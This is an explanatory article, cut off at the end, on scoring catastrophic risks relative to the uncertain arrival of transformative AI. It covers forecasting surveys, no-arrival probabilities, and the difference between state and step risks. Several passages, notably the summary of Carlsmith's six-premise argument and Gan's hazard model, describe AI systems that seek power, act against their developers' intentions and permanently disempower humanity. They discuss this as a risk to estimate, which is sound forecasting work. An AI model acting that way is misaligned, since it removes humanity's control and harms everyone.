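# Scoring risks relative to the arrival of transformative AI when it may come late, in several steps, or never

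## What it means to score a risk relative to transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers often compare catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, by giving each a risk score, which is a number or rank for how serious it is. A danger that is small this decade may be large in the next, so a score has to refer to some period. Many forecasts use calendar dates ("by 2050"). Some scoring schemes instead define periods relative to TAI: well before it arrives, shortly before, during its arrival and afterwards.

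A scheme's anchor is the date, event or measured quantity that fixes the period a score covers. In a forecast for 2050 the anchor is a date, while in a TAI-relative scheme it is a future event with no agreed date. The periods before and after that event are stages. A score's horizon is the last date it covers, such as 2100 for "the chance of an engineered pandemic before 2100". Many of the problems with TAI-relative scores arise because a score like "the chance of an engineered pandemic before TAI" has no horizon unless the author adds one.

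### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the term two definitions on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as momentous as the coming of farming or of industry. The detailed one admits any AI that meets at least one of three conditions:

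- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

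Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other and that both leave a lot to individual judgment. They are also awkward to use for scoring because their conditions put the arrival at different times. A system meets the jobs condition as soon as it can do the work, even if no employer has bought it yet. Historians could apply the science condition only long afterwards, once people agreed on what deserved the credit.

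In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand how large a change it describes, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

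Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set a lower bar for "transformative AI" in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two raters can therefore give dates for "TAI" that are decades apart only because one means the middle level and the other means Karnofsky's definition.

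### Why analysts use it as a reference point

In March 2024, the think tank Convergence Analysis argued for treating TAI as a key milestone because the concept has a wide but well-defined scope, focuses on effects on society, and does not depend on any particular form of AI. It defined TAI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". To show that such changes do not require human-like or superhuman general intelligence, it listed examples: automation that brings mass unemployment, a narrow system that ends energy scarcity, a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself, and a malicious actor who uses AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

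The think tank Convergence Analysis holds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting technique yields reliable predictions in this field. It recommends complementing forecasting with scenario planning, which tests strategies against several possible futures. The TAI milestone suits this method because it lets an analyst describe what would be dangerous around the arrival of TAI without first settling when that will be. Economists also use the concept. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, organises the field around nine challenges, including safety risks and the dynamics of the transition.

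Calling the arrival of TAI "well-defined" is an overstatement. The think tank Convergence Analysis prefers to judge it by the automation of tasks, but the thresholds it collects vary widely. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposes near-complete automation, while surveys tend to ask about 80 to 100% of tasks. A Google DeepMind classification associates rapid social change with systems that outperform at least half of skilled adults. Convergence Analysis itself uses "a large fraction of current tasks".

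The virus example also raises a problem that matters more for scoring risks than for planning scenarios. If an AI-designed pandemic that kills nearly everyone counts as an arrival of TAI, then by definition it cannot happen before TAI. The wording of the anchor therefore excludes the worst cases of biological risk from the early stages. A scheme can avoid this by defining the anchor by what AI systems can do, or by specifying that a catastrophe does not itself count as the transformation.

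Convergence Analysis adds that the date on which TAI is developed differs from the date on which it transforms society, because deployment and adoption come in between. It thinks the gap could be short, because people adopt new technologies faster than they used to and AI agents that act on their own goals might not wait for anyone to adopt them. A rater still has to know whether "TAI" in a column heading refers to the development of the technology or to the transformation of society.

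Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the gap will be long. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone on the way to TAI. They argue that a nuclear explosion was a real milestone because everyone could observe it and its effects were immediate. AGI has neither property, in their view, because no capability threshold has special significance and economic effects depend on products, training, reorganisation and law, which took decades to catch up with electricity and computing. They also object to definitions based on impact, because such a definition describes the state of the world and nobody can apply it to a system on the day of its release.

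TAI is an impact-based concept, so the last point applies to it too. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a scoring scheme doesn't require anyone to recognize TAI on the day it arrives. It requires that risks differ before and after the change, and that someone can eventually place the boundary, since otherwise nobody could check the scores. The argument does undermine the idea of TAI as a single moment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the industrial revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. If TAI unfolds like the industrial revolution, the "during" stage could last longer than the stage before it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about AI systems improving themselves without limit, in which case some effects could arrive abruptly.

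### The Longterm Wiki's grid

A compact example of TAI-relative scoring is the "Controlled Vocabulary for Longtermist Analysis", a proposed list of standard terms for people who give great weight to the long-run future. It comes from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small organisation that builds estimation and forecasting software. The document is an internal draft on QURI's Longterm Wiki, an experimental site whose text relies heavily on language models, and where a number without a citation may well be a model's guess. The draft's scores are illustrative and unsuitable for quoting as estimates of risk, but it states the problem clearly. It may stay a draft, because according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the institute has stopped new research and has no full-time employees, and the wiki is not among the projects it promises to keep running.

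The vocabulary has four stages: Near (well before TAI), Mid (shortly before), TAI (during the transformation) and Post-TAI. A table sets these stages against domains of risk, with a score from 1 to 10 in each cell. Two of the rows are shown below.

| Risk domain | Near | Mid | TAI | Post-TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Misaligned-AI | 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

"Bio" covers biological threats, and "Misaligned-AI" covers AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want. With these illustrative numbers, biological risk is the larger concern in the two early stages, and misaligned AI is the larger concern once the transformation is under way. A single score for each risk would hide this change. For example, the unweighted averages of the two rows are 6 and 6.25, so a reader would think the risks were nearly equal at every stage.

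Even those averages aren't fully justified, because scores from 1 to 10 only rank the risks. An 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4, and the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 7 to 8. The draft's planned switch to probability times severity would give the numbers a unit. In a hypothetical example, a 1% chance of an event that kills half of humanity is an expected loss of 0.5% of humanity, while a 10% chance of an event that kills 1% of humanity is an expected loss of 0.1%, so the first risk is five times as large. However, a probability must refer to a definite period, and the stages don't have definite lengths.

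Writers may also attach optional annotations to a stage or score, and the draft's four examples do rather different jobs:

- "~2028" ties the entry to the calendar. For someone who expects TAI in 2030 that year is Mid; for someone who expects it in 2045 it is Near.
- "TAI-50% capability" places the entry partway along a scale of AI ability, which presupposes that such a scale exists and that TAI marks the top of it.
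- "10^28 FLOP threshold" refers to computing power, counted in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs in training a model.
- "assuming 2035 timeline" states a condition. It turns the score into a conditional risk, the danger given that TAI comes in 2035, and leaves open how likely that date is.

The last of these is the most useful to anyone who later has to combine scores, because it records what the rater was imagining.

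Scoring risks relative to TAI separates disagreement about a risk from disagreement about when TAI will arrive. Suppose one analyst expects TAI in 2030, another expects it in 2045, and both rate misaligned AI for the year 2035. Using the grid's numbers, the first answers 8 because 2035 is five years after TAI, and the second answers 2 because it is ten years before. They may agree completely about misaligned AI and differ only on the date. With the grid, both can fill in 2, 5, 10 and 8 and debate the date separately. An analyst who later moves the expected arrival back by five years also need not rescore every risk.

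### Where the grid breaks

This works only if the risk depends on how close TAI is and on nothing else about the date. The draft lists very different timelines as an open question, and the Bio score of 4 for the Near stage shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that biological catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, that the count starts in 2026, and that Mid covers the last two years before TAI. For an analyst who expects TAI in 2030, Near lasts two years and carries a total risk of about 1.0%, while for one who expects it in 2045, Near lasts 17 years and the total is about 8.2%. The two analysts agree if the score measures danger per year, but differ by a factor of eight if it measures danger over the whole stage. A 4 alone could mean either, and the planned move to probabilities would require specifying which.

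According to Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, scenarios in which TAI emerges within a decade are probably among the most treacherous, because society would have little time to prepare. If that is right, the score in the TAI column also depends on the date, and a 10 from someone who expects TAI in 2030 refers to a less prepared world than a 10 from someone who expects it in 2045.

The draft's next open question is what to do if TAI does not arrive. In that case, the Misaligned-AI score of 8 for Post-TAI describes nothing, because there are no post-TAI years. The problem is less visible in the earlier columns. "Shortly before" is counted back from the arrival, so without one Mid has no end, and nobody can say where it begins either. Biological risk continues, but the grid has no column for it in this case. The Post-TAI column is also empty if TAI arrives after the horizon, for example in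 2130 when the horizon is 2100. How likely such an outcome is remains disputed, but any probability above zero makes the 8 ambiguous. It could be the danger given that TAI arrives, or the danger discounted for the chance that it does not.

The remaining open question is how to score a risk if AI brings several transformations. This creates the opposite problem, because too many columns apply at once. Suppose AI first brings a change the size of electricity and, some years later, one the size of the industrial revolution. A year shortly before the second change is Post-TAI counted from the first, with a Bio score of 5, but Mid counted from the second, with a Bio score of 7. A reader would probably take the 5 to mean that the danger has passed its peak, while on the second count it is still rising towards 8. Raters cannot solve this by assuming that a small change always comes first and a large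 one always follows. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to anything broader, and that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change with no lesser transformation beforehand as a warning.

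## Estimating the chance that it does not arrive

Anyone who scores risks by their distance from TAI needs to know how likely it is that TAI stays away for the whole period the score covers. Forecasts made since 2021 imply answers between about 15% and 97% for the years up to 2100. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI. A good deal of it comes from forecasters who had different events in mind, and some from the word "never", which covers at least four situations:

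- TAI may be impossible. Perhaps no system could meet the definition, or none could at a price anyone would pay.
- Something may prevent it. Governments could ban it, or a nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy the industry that would have built it.
- People may abandon it. It could be possible and legal, and investors could still stop paying because the returns disappoint them.
- It may come, but only after the horizon.

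A score with a horizon needs the sum of all four, which is the no-arrival probability. Nobody has to decide whether a ban would be permanent, because a ban that ends in 2110 and one that never ends would both prevent TAI from arriving before 2100. The sum can also be checked in January 2100, when people will know whether TAI arrived before that year, whereas nobody will ever be able to confirm that it never arrives.

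The breakdown still matters, because a catastrophe that stops AI research may be one of the risks being scored. The chance of an engineered pandemic that ends the computer industry in 2040, for example, counts toward both the pandemic score and the probability of no arrival. Some surveys also leave out catastrophes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that one of the main questions in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Answers to that question exclude futures in which a war or a plague comes before TAI, so a scorer has to add the probability of those futures. If, for illustration, the chance of no arrival is 20% without such a disruption, and there is a 5% chance of a disruption that rules TAI out before the horizon, the total chance of no arrival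 is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%.

### A distribution that stops short of 100%

Let F(t) be the probability that TAI has arrived by date t. For an event that is sure to happen, F climbs to 1. For TAI it may level off lower, and the simplest way to write this is

F(t) = q × G(t)

where q is the chance that TAI arrives before the horizon and G(t) is the chance that it has arrived by date t, given that it does arrive before the horizon. G reaches 1 and F reaches only q. The no-arrival probability is 1 − q. Mathematicians call a distribution like F defective, since some of its probability has no date attached.

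Calculating a mean arrival date requires multiplying each date by its probability and adding the results, but the probability 1 − q has no date. If "never" counts as a date infinitely far away, the mean is infinite even when 1 − q is only 1%. If the missing probability is all late arrival, a mean may exist, but it depends on dates that nobody estimated. With 20% of the probability after 2100, moving the average of those late dates from 2150 to 3000 moves the overall mean by 170 years.

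The median is more robust. It is the date at which F reaches one half, so it falls where G(t) = 0.5/q. When q is 0.8, that is the 62.5th percentile of G, and when q is 0.6, it is about the 83rd. At q = 0.5, the median is the date on which G reaches 1. If q is lower than that, there is no median before the horizon, and the forecast is that TAI will arrive after the horizon, if at all.

People often avoid the difficulty by giving a conditional median, the middle date among the futures in which TAI does arrive. This median always exists, but it leaves out q. Suppose two raters both say "2050, if it comes", but one thinks arrival before 2100 is 95% likely and the other 30%. The first then puts 47.5% on TAI by 2050, and the second 15%. A scheme that stored only the year would record the same forecast for both.

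### What the 2026 expert panel said

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked separately whether AGI will arrive and when. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions) for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

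The median expert gave 80%. For the date, given that it happens, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Treated as a single distribution with q = 0.8, the answers come out like this:

| Year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So on this reading, the experts give AGI even odds of arriving by about 2057, not 2050. That date is the 62.5th percentile of G, estimated with a straight line between 2050 and 2065. In the overall column, the forecast gives 20% each to arrival by 2039, in 2039–2050, in 2050–2065, and in 2065–2100, and to no AGI before 2100. Someone scoring a risk for 2050 would therefore give a 60% chance that it falls before AGI, and in a third of those futures AGI does not arrive before 2100.

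Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

The dates may be too late. The median expert expected the best AI model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to move G earlier, but a weaker reason to change q, because the missing 20% includes futures with bans and wars as well as slow progress.

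The 80% is also the chance of a panel's verdict about a capability, whereas TAI is a change in society. The same survey came closer to TAI when it asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts on average put 24% on a "technology of the millennium", the level of agriculture, and 11% on the level above it, which Silver compares to the rise of humans. That adds up to 35% for an impact by 2040 on the scale this terminology calls transformative, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second a product of medians, so the gap proves little. But it would make sense for society to change that much before a machine can beat top professionals at everything.

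A more serious weakness is that the table combines medians taken across a panel, and such medians need not describe any distribution that a real person holds. Three invented raters show how far off the result can be:

| Rater | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it arrives | Chance by 2050, if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| Ben | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
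| Carla | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |

The group's median chance of arrival is 80% and its median year is 2050, as in the institute's survey. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median year gives 40% by 2050. But the median of the three overall answers is 16%, and nobody in the group is near 40%. A real panel has more members and probably fewer gaps between their answers, but its members still disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. The 40% is best treated as a rough estimate. Multiplying q by G for each person before combining the answers would give a better one.

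### Older estimates, and what they were estimates of

In 2022 the same institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives median probabilities of 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 for superforecasters, and 45.5% and 85.0% for experts. The implied probabilities of no arrival by 2100 are about 25% and 15%. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered.

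Dividing the 2050 figure by the 2100 figure gives a rough estimate of G. Among the futures in which AGI arrives by 2100, superforecasters in 2022 put about 27% before 2050, and experts put about 54%. By 2026 the superforecasters' conditional median had moved up to 2047, so they put more than half before 2050. Their q rose only from 75% to 80% over the same period. This suggests that four years of fast progress changed superforecasters' views about when AGI would arrive much more than their views about whether it would. The evidence is weak, though, because the panels, the definitions and the people who decide whether AGI exists all differ.

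The tournament's forecasts also depend heavily on how TAI is defined. The organisers asked for the chance that world output in some year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%, which they used as their definition of TAI in a follow-up survey. The median superforecaster gave 2.75% and the median expert 19%. Superforecasters' probability of no arrival is therefore about 25% if TAI means AGI that Bostrom would recognise, and about 97% if it means explosive economic growth.

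Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, also reached a high probability of no arrival, using a different method. He asked what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not appeared. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost.

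Davidson starts from a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For an invention that has not appeared after n years of trying, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it will appear in the next year. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which Davidson rejects as far too high. He prefers a starting chance of about 1 in 300, based on the record of other ambitious technologies. In his standard set-up, the chance for the next year after n years without success is 1/(300 + n). After 65 years it has fallen only to 1 in 365, because someone who initially thought the problem was that hard learns little from 65 years without success.

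Under any rule of this kind AGI comes eventually, provided people keep trying. Davidson therefore adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, gives it a starting weight w, and lets each year of failure raise that weight by Bayes' rule:

new weight = w / (w + (1 − w) × s)

Here s is the chance of seeing no AGI up to 2020 if AGI is in fact possible. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, s is about 82%, so a weight of 20% on impossibility rises only to 23%. With a starting chance of 1 in 10, s is about 12% and the weight rises to 67%. The failure to build AGI by 2020 is therefore strong evidence of impossibility only if the starting chance was high. Davidson finds a jump from 20% to 67% implausible and counts it as a reason not to start as high as 1 in 10.

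Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible and combines several ways of counting attempts: by calendar years, researchers' working years and computing power. It gives 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The probability of no arrival by 2100 is therefore 80%, most of which is late arrival rather than impossibility. Other inputs that Davidson considers defensible change that 80% to 65% or 95%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) dates the central estimate's 10% point to about 2044 and its 50% and 90% points to after 2100. A conditional median is most misleading in this case, because it would turn a forecast of "probably not this century" into an ordinary-looking year.

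A scorer in 2026 should probably not use Davidson's 80%. He left out evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI and offered the result as a prior for others to update. The expert panel had that evidence and, using a different definition of AGI, put the no-arrival probability at 20%. Davidson's method is still useful, especially in giving a separate weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which a scorer can revise as years pass.

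### How surveys lose the answer

Many published forecasts give no probability that the AI never arrives, because the people who designed the question or processed the replies left no room for one. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers also asked when a system would pass a long Turing test and three other tests, and forecasters could answer only with years. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which leaves 5% for everything after 2120, including never. The milestone was easier than AGI, which explains some of the confidence, but a forecaster who thought there was a 25% chance that no system would ever pass could not have entered that.

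The AI Impacts survey has the same problem. Its organisers asked half of the researchers for the probability of arrival by fixed years, and the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that it ever arrives has no number of years to give for 90%. In the 2023 round, the median answer to the 90% question for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 100 years. The mean was about a million years. A few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, and some of them may have meant "never".

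The analysis then removed more of the doubt. Earlier analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. Such a curve can match two of the answers exactly but generally not the third. Adamczewski shows a respondent who thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve reached 99.98% by that date. The fit had cut the respondent's 10% chance that the event would take longer or never happen to 0.02%. A better fit would not fully solve this, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, whatever chance the respondent gave to the event never happening.

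The effect on the headline dates is small. When Adamczewski refitted the replies with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly moved. But that forecast is mostly of interest for its early and middle years, while the probability of no arrival depends on its far end, where the method of combining respondents' forecasts matters more. For the full automation of labour in 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500 a majority are close to certain of arrival, so the median implies almost no chance of non-arrival, but a sizeable minority with low curves keeps the mean well below the median.

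A forecasting question can exclude the possibility of no arrival through the range of dates it allows. On Metaculus, users predict dates and quantities by drawing a probability curve, and whoever writes the question sets the limits and decides whether each is open or closed. In *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, a participant replying to the user jkraybill explained that the cumulative curve must equal 1 at a closed upper limit. If a question asks when TAI will arrive and has a closed limit at 2100, every forecaster must therefore give a 100% probability that it arrives by then. An open limit lets forecasters place probability beyond the range. For example, Metaculus' *What will be the best proven upper bound on the infimum*, an obscure mathematics question with three forecasters, shows 22.8% above its upper limit. On a question about arrival dates, that figure would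 be the no-arrival probability, with "late" and "never" pooled, which is all a score needs.

Lists of scenarios are harder to judge, and one led to a public dispute. In its first survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to compare scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that the slow scenario already described a great deal of progress, close to AGI in his view, and that the list had no option for anyone who expected AI to stall.

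Defenders of the survey replied that panelists had to pick the scenario that best matched the world of 2030, so "slow" would be the nearest match even if progress fell short of it. One survey author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic answered that a list whose lowest option is so high may change what respondents consider normal, and that nobody can rule this out by looking at the survey responses.

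The defenders are right that pessimists could choose the slow scenario, but that choice doesn't give a probability of no arrival, because it covers both people who expect household robots by 2030 and people who expect nothing new. The institute first reported 28% for the slow scenario, and no one can say how much of that reflects an expected stall. One defender granted that adding an option for progress below all three scenarios might have been an improvement.

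During the argument, it also emerged that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the replies as probabilities. The two can differ. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, although the panelist's probability is 20%. The institute corrected its wording. It had asked about a future vote so that it could later score the forecasts for accuracy. Forecasts on the 2026 AGI question can also be scored this way, but they avoid the confusion because panelists gave the probability of a majority verdict.

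### Asking for the number

The steps below combine two methods already in use with a breakdown of the no-arrival probability and some checks. The first method is the institute's two-part question. The second is a Metaculus format that pairs a yes-or-no question with a question about a date or quantity, so that forecasters can give one curve for "if yes" and another for "if no". The combination is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

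1. Write down the event, the horizon and who will decide whether the event has happened. Say whether the rater should allow for wars, pandemics and bans. For a risk score the answer should be yes.
2. Ask for the probability that the event happens before the horizon. This is q. Ask for the probability that it does not happen as well, and check that the two add up to 100%.
3. Ask the rater to divide the no-arrival probability between impossible, prevented, abandoned and later than the horizon. A future goes under the main reason why TAI is absent, so a ban that lasts until 2110 belongs under prevented.
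4. Ask for dates, given that the event happens before the horizon: the years by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely.
5. Multiply, and show the rater the overall probabilities. Many people who say "80%, and 2050 if it happens" will not have noticed that they are committed to 40% by 2050.
6. Name two or three years and ask directly for the overall probability by each. The order of the question matters here. For the automation of retail sales, Adamczewski reports that the median respondent gave 50% when asked about 2043, but when asked for the year of 50% likelihood, only about 15% of respondents named one that late. If the direct answers disagree with the products from step 5, the rater should revise one or the other and keep a note of the gap.
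7. Store q, the breakdown and the dates separately for each rater.

An invented rater with a horizon of 2100 puts q at 70%. The other 30% consists of 3 points for impossible, 9 for prevented, 5 for abandoned and 13 for later. The conditional dates are 2038, 2052 and 2070. Multiplying q by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2052 gives a 35% chance by that year, and the even-odds date falls at about 2067. If the rater thinks that is too late, either q or the dates must change, and the breakdown helps to locate the mistake. The rater then needs to estimate how many of the 9 points for prevention come from catastrophes that the scheme also scores as risks. If the answer is 4, those 4 points cover futures in which a listed risk has already happened and prevented TAI.

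## Scoring the futures without transformative AI

After choosing a probability that transformative AI never arrives, a rater still has to score each risk for those futures. Most of the risk from misaligned AI disappears in them, but pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes remain possible and have more years in which to happen. A scheme that treats all risks the same way there will compare them incorrectly.

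### Risks that build up and risks that come with a change

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows as long as that condition lasts. For example, until people can deflect large asteroids, each year adds a little to the chance that one has struck. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and people face it once, no matter when they make the move. Toby Ord calls this a transition risk in *The Precipice*, according to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*.

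State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous state sooner. According to the wiki entry *state vs step risk*, transition risks, of which AI is perhaps the clearest example, give no general reason to hurry or to wait.

If a state risk has a hazard rate of h per year, the chance that the catastrophe happens within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 0.1% a year, that is 0.8% over 8 years and 7.0% over 73. When the rate changes over time, the scorer can add up the rates to get a total H and convert it to a probability with 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for monthly rates. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

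*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) used the distinction to ask whether humanity would be safer with a later arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. McAleese guessed that an ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. He compared that reduction with Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which together add about 0.003% a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes some 300 times as much risk as it adds. There is little evidence for the one-point figure, but the conclusion would hold even if it were ten times too high.

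The conclusion changes once the calculation includes other new technologies. McAleese counts engineered pandemics as a transition risk of their own, and again uses Ord's figures for this century: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for others. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These dangers can arise without TAI, so they remain in the no-TAI branch. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% amounts to about 0.09% a year, nearly thirty times the total for the state risks. The estimated danger of the branch therefore depends heavily on whether the scorer includes engineered pandemics.

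McAleese also assumes that an ASI with the right goals could eliminate every other existential risk. Without that assumption, the world loses no protection if ASI never arrives.

Late arrival and no arrival affect transition risk differently. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models technological progress as a series of experiments, some of them dangerous. In a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it explains that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk because people never run the advanced experiments, whereas running the same experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. Running them faster does raise the cumulative risk if doubling the pace more than doubles the danger. Likewise, TAI poses no transition risk if it never arrives, but delaying it from 2035 to 2055 reduces that risk only if people use the twenty years to make it safer.

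A score that stops at 2100 counts no transition risk from TAI that arrives in 2110, just as it counts none if TAI never arrives, although people will still face the danger ten years after the cutoff. A rater who has recorded how much of the probability of no arrival by 2100 comes from later arrival can say how much of the danger is postponed rather than removed.

A stall short of TAI may not remove all risk from AI. Gan applies Bostrom's distinction between step and state hazards to AI development. Training a stronger model carries a step hazard, while keeping an existing model in use carries a state hazard, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. A rater who expects dangerous systems that never transform society should therefore enter a small number for misaligned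 AI in the no-TAI column, and should enter zero only if they rule such systems out.

### Four ways to treat the branch

A scorer can drop the no-TAI branch and rescale the other probabilities so they add up to 100%. Open Philanthropy did this in an essay contest when it asked for the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control, given that AGI is developed by 2070. The result is useful to people who are preparing for TAI and want to know how badly its arrival might go, but it doesn't show how urgent that work is compared with work on pandemics.

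Counting the branch as zero gives an overall probability instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did so with a chain of six premises, all with a horizon of 2070. His subject was AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

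1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
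6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The multiplication assigns zero risk to the 35% of futures in which nobody can afford to build such systems by 2070, which is reasonable because this catastrophe requires them. Carlsmith warned that the product is still a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. He also noted that the number would be higher with a later horizon or if the systems were assumed to arrive.

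Carlsmith gives a 65% probability that the systems become feasible, and dividing the product of his probabilities by 65% gives the risk if they do, which is 7.9%. If "arrival" also requires strong incentives to build the systems, the divisor is 65% × 80%, or 52%, and the risk is 9.9%. A scorer comparing Carlsmith's conditional risk with somebody else's has to choose which step in his argument counts as the arrival of TAI.

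Assigning the same zero to pandemics would be a mistake, because a pandemic can happen without TAI. Both treatments are defensible for risks that TAI brings but misleading for risks that already exist.

The scorer could also report both the risk given that TAI arrives and the chance that it does. Carlsmith's chain comes close to this, because he states the feasibility premise separately and invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers. Someone who thinks feasibility by 2070 is 90% likely can replace his 65% and get 7.1% for the whole chain. These two numbers are enough for a transition risk, which is zero if TAI never arrives, but they leave out the risk without TAI, which is where a state risk is largest.

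Giving the no-TAI branch its own column fills that gap. Each risk then has one value for futures with TAI and another for futures without it, and the same two weights apply to every risk. Raters have to make one more judgment per risk, often about a future they have hardly thought about. Scenario planners routinely weight outcomes across branches this way, but no published TAI-relative scheme appears to have such a column, so using one here is a proposal.

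### The treatments applied to one example

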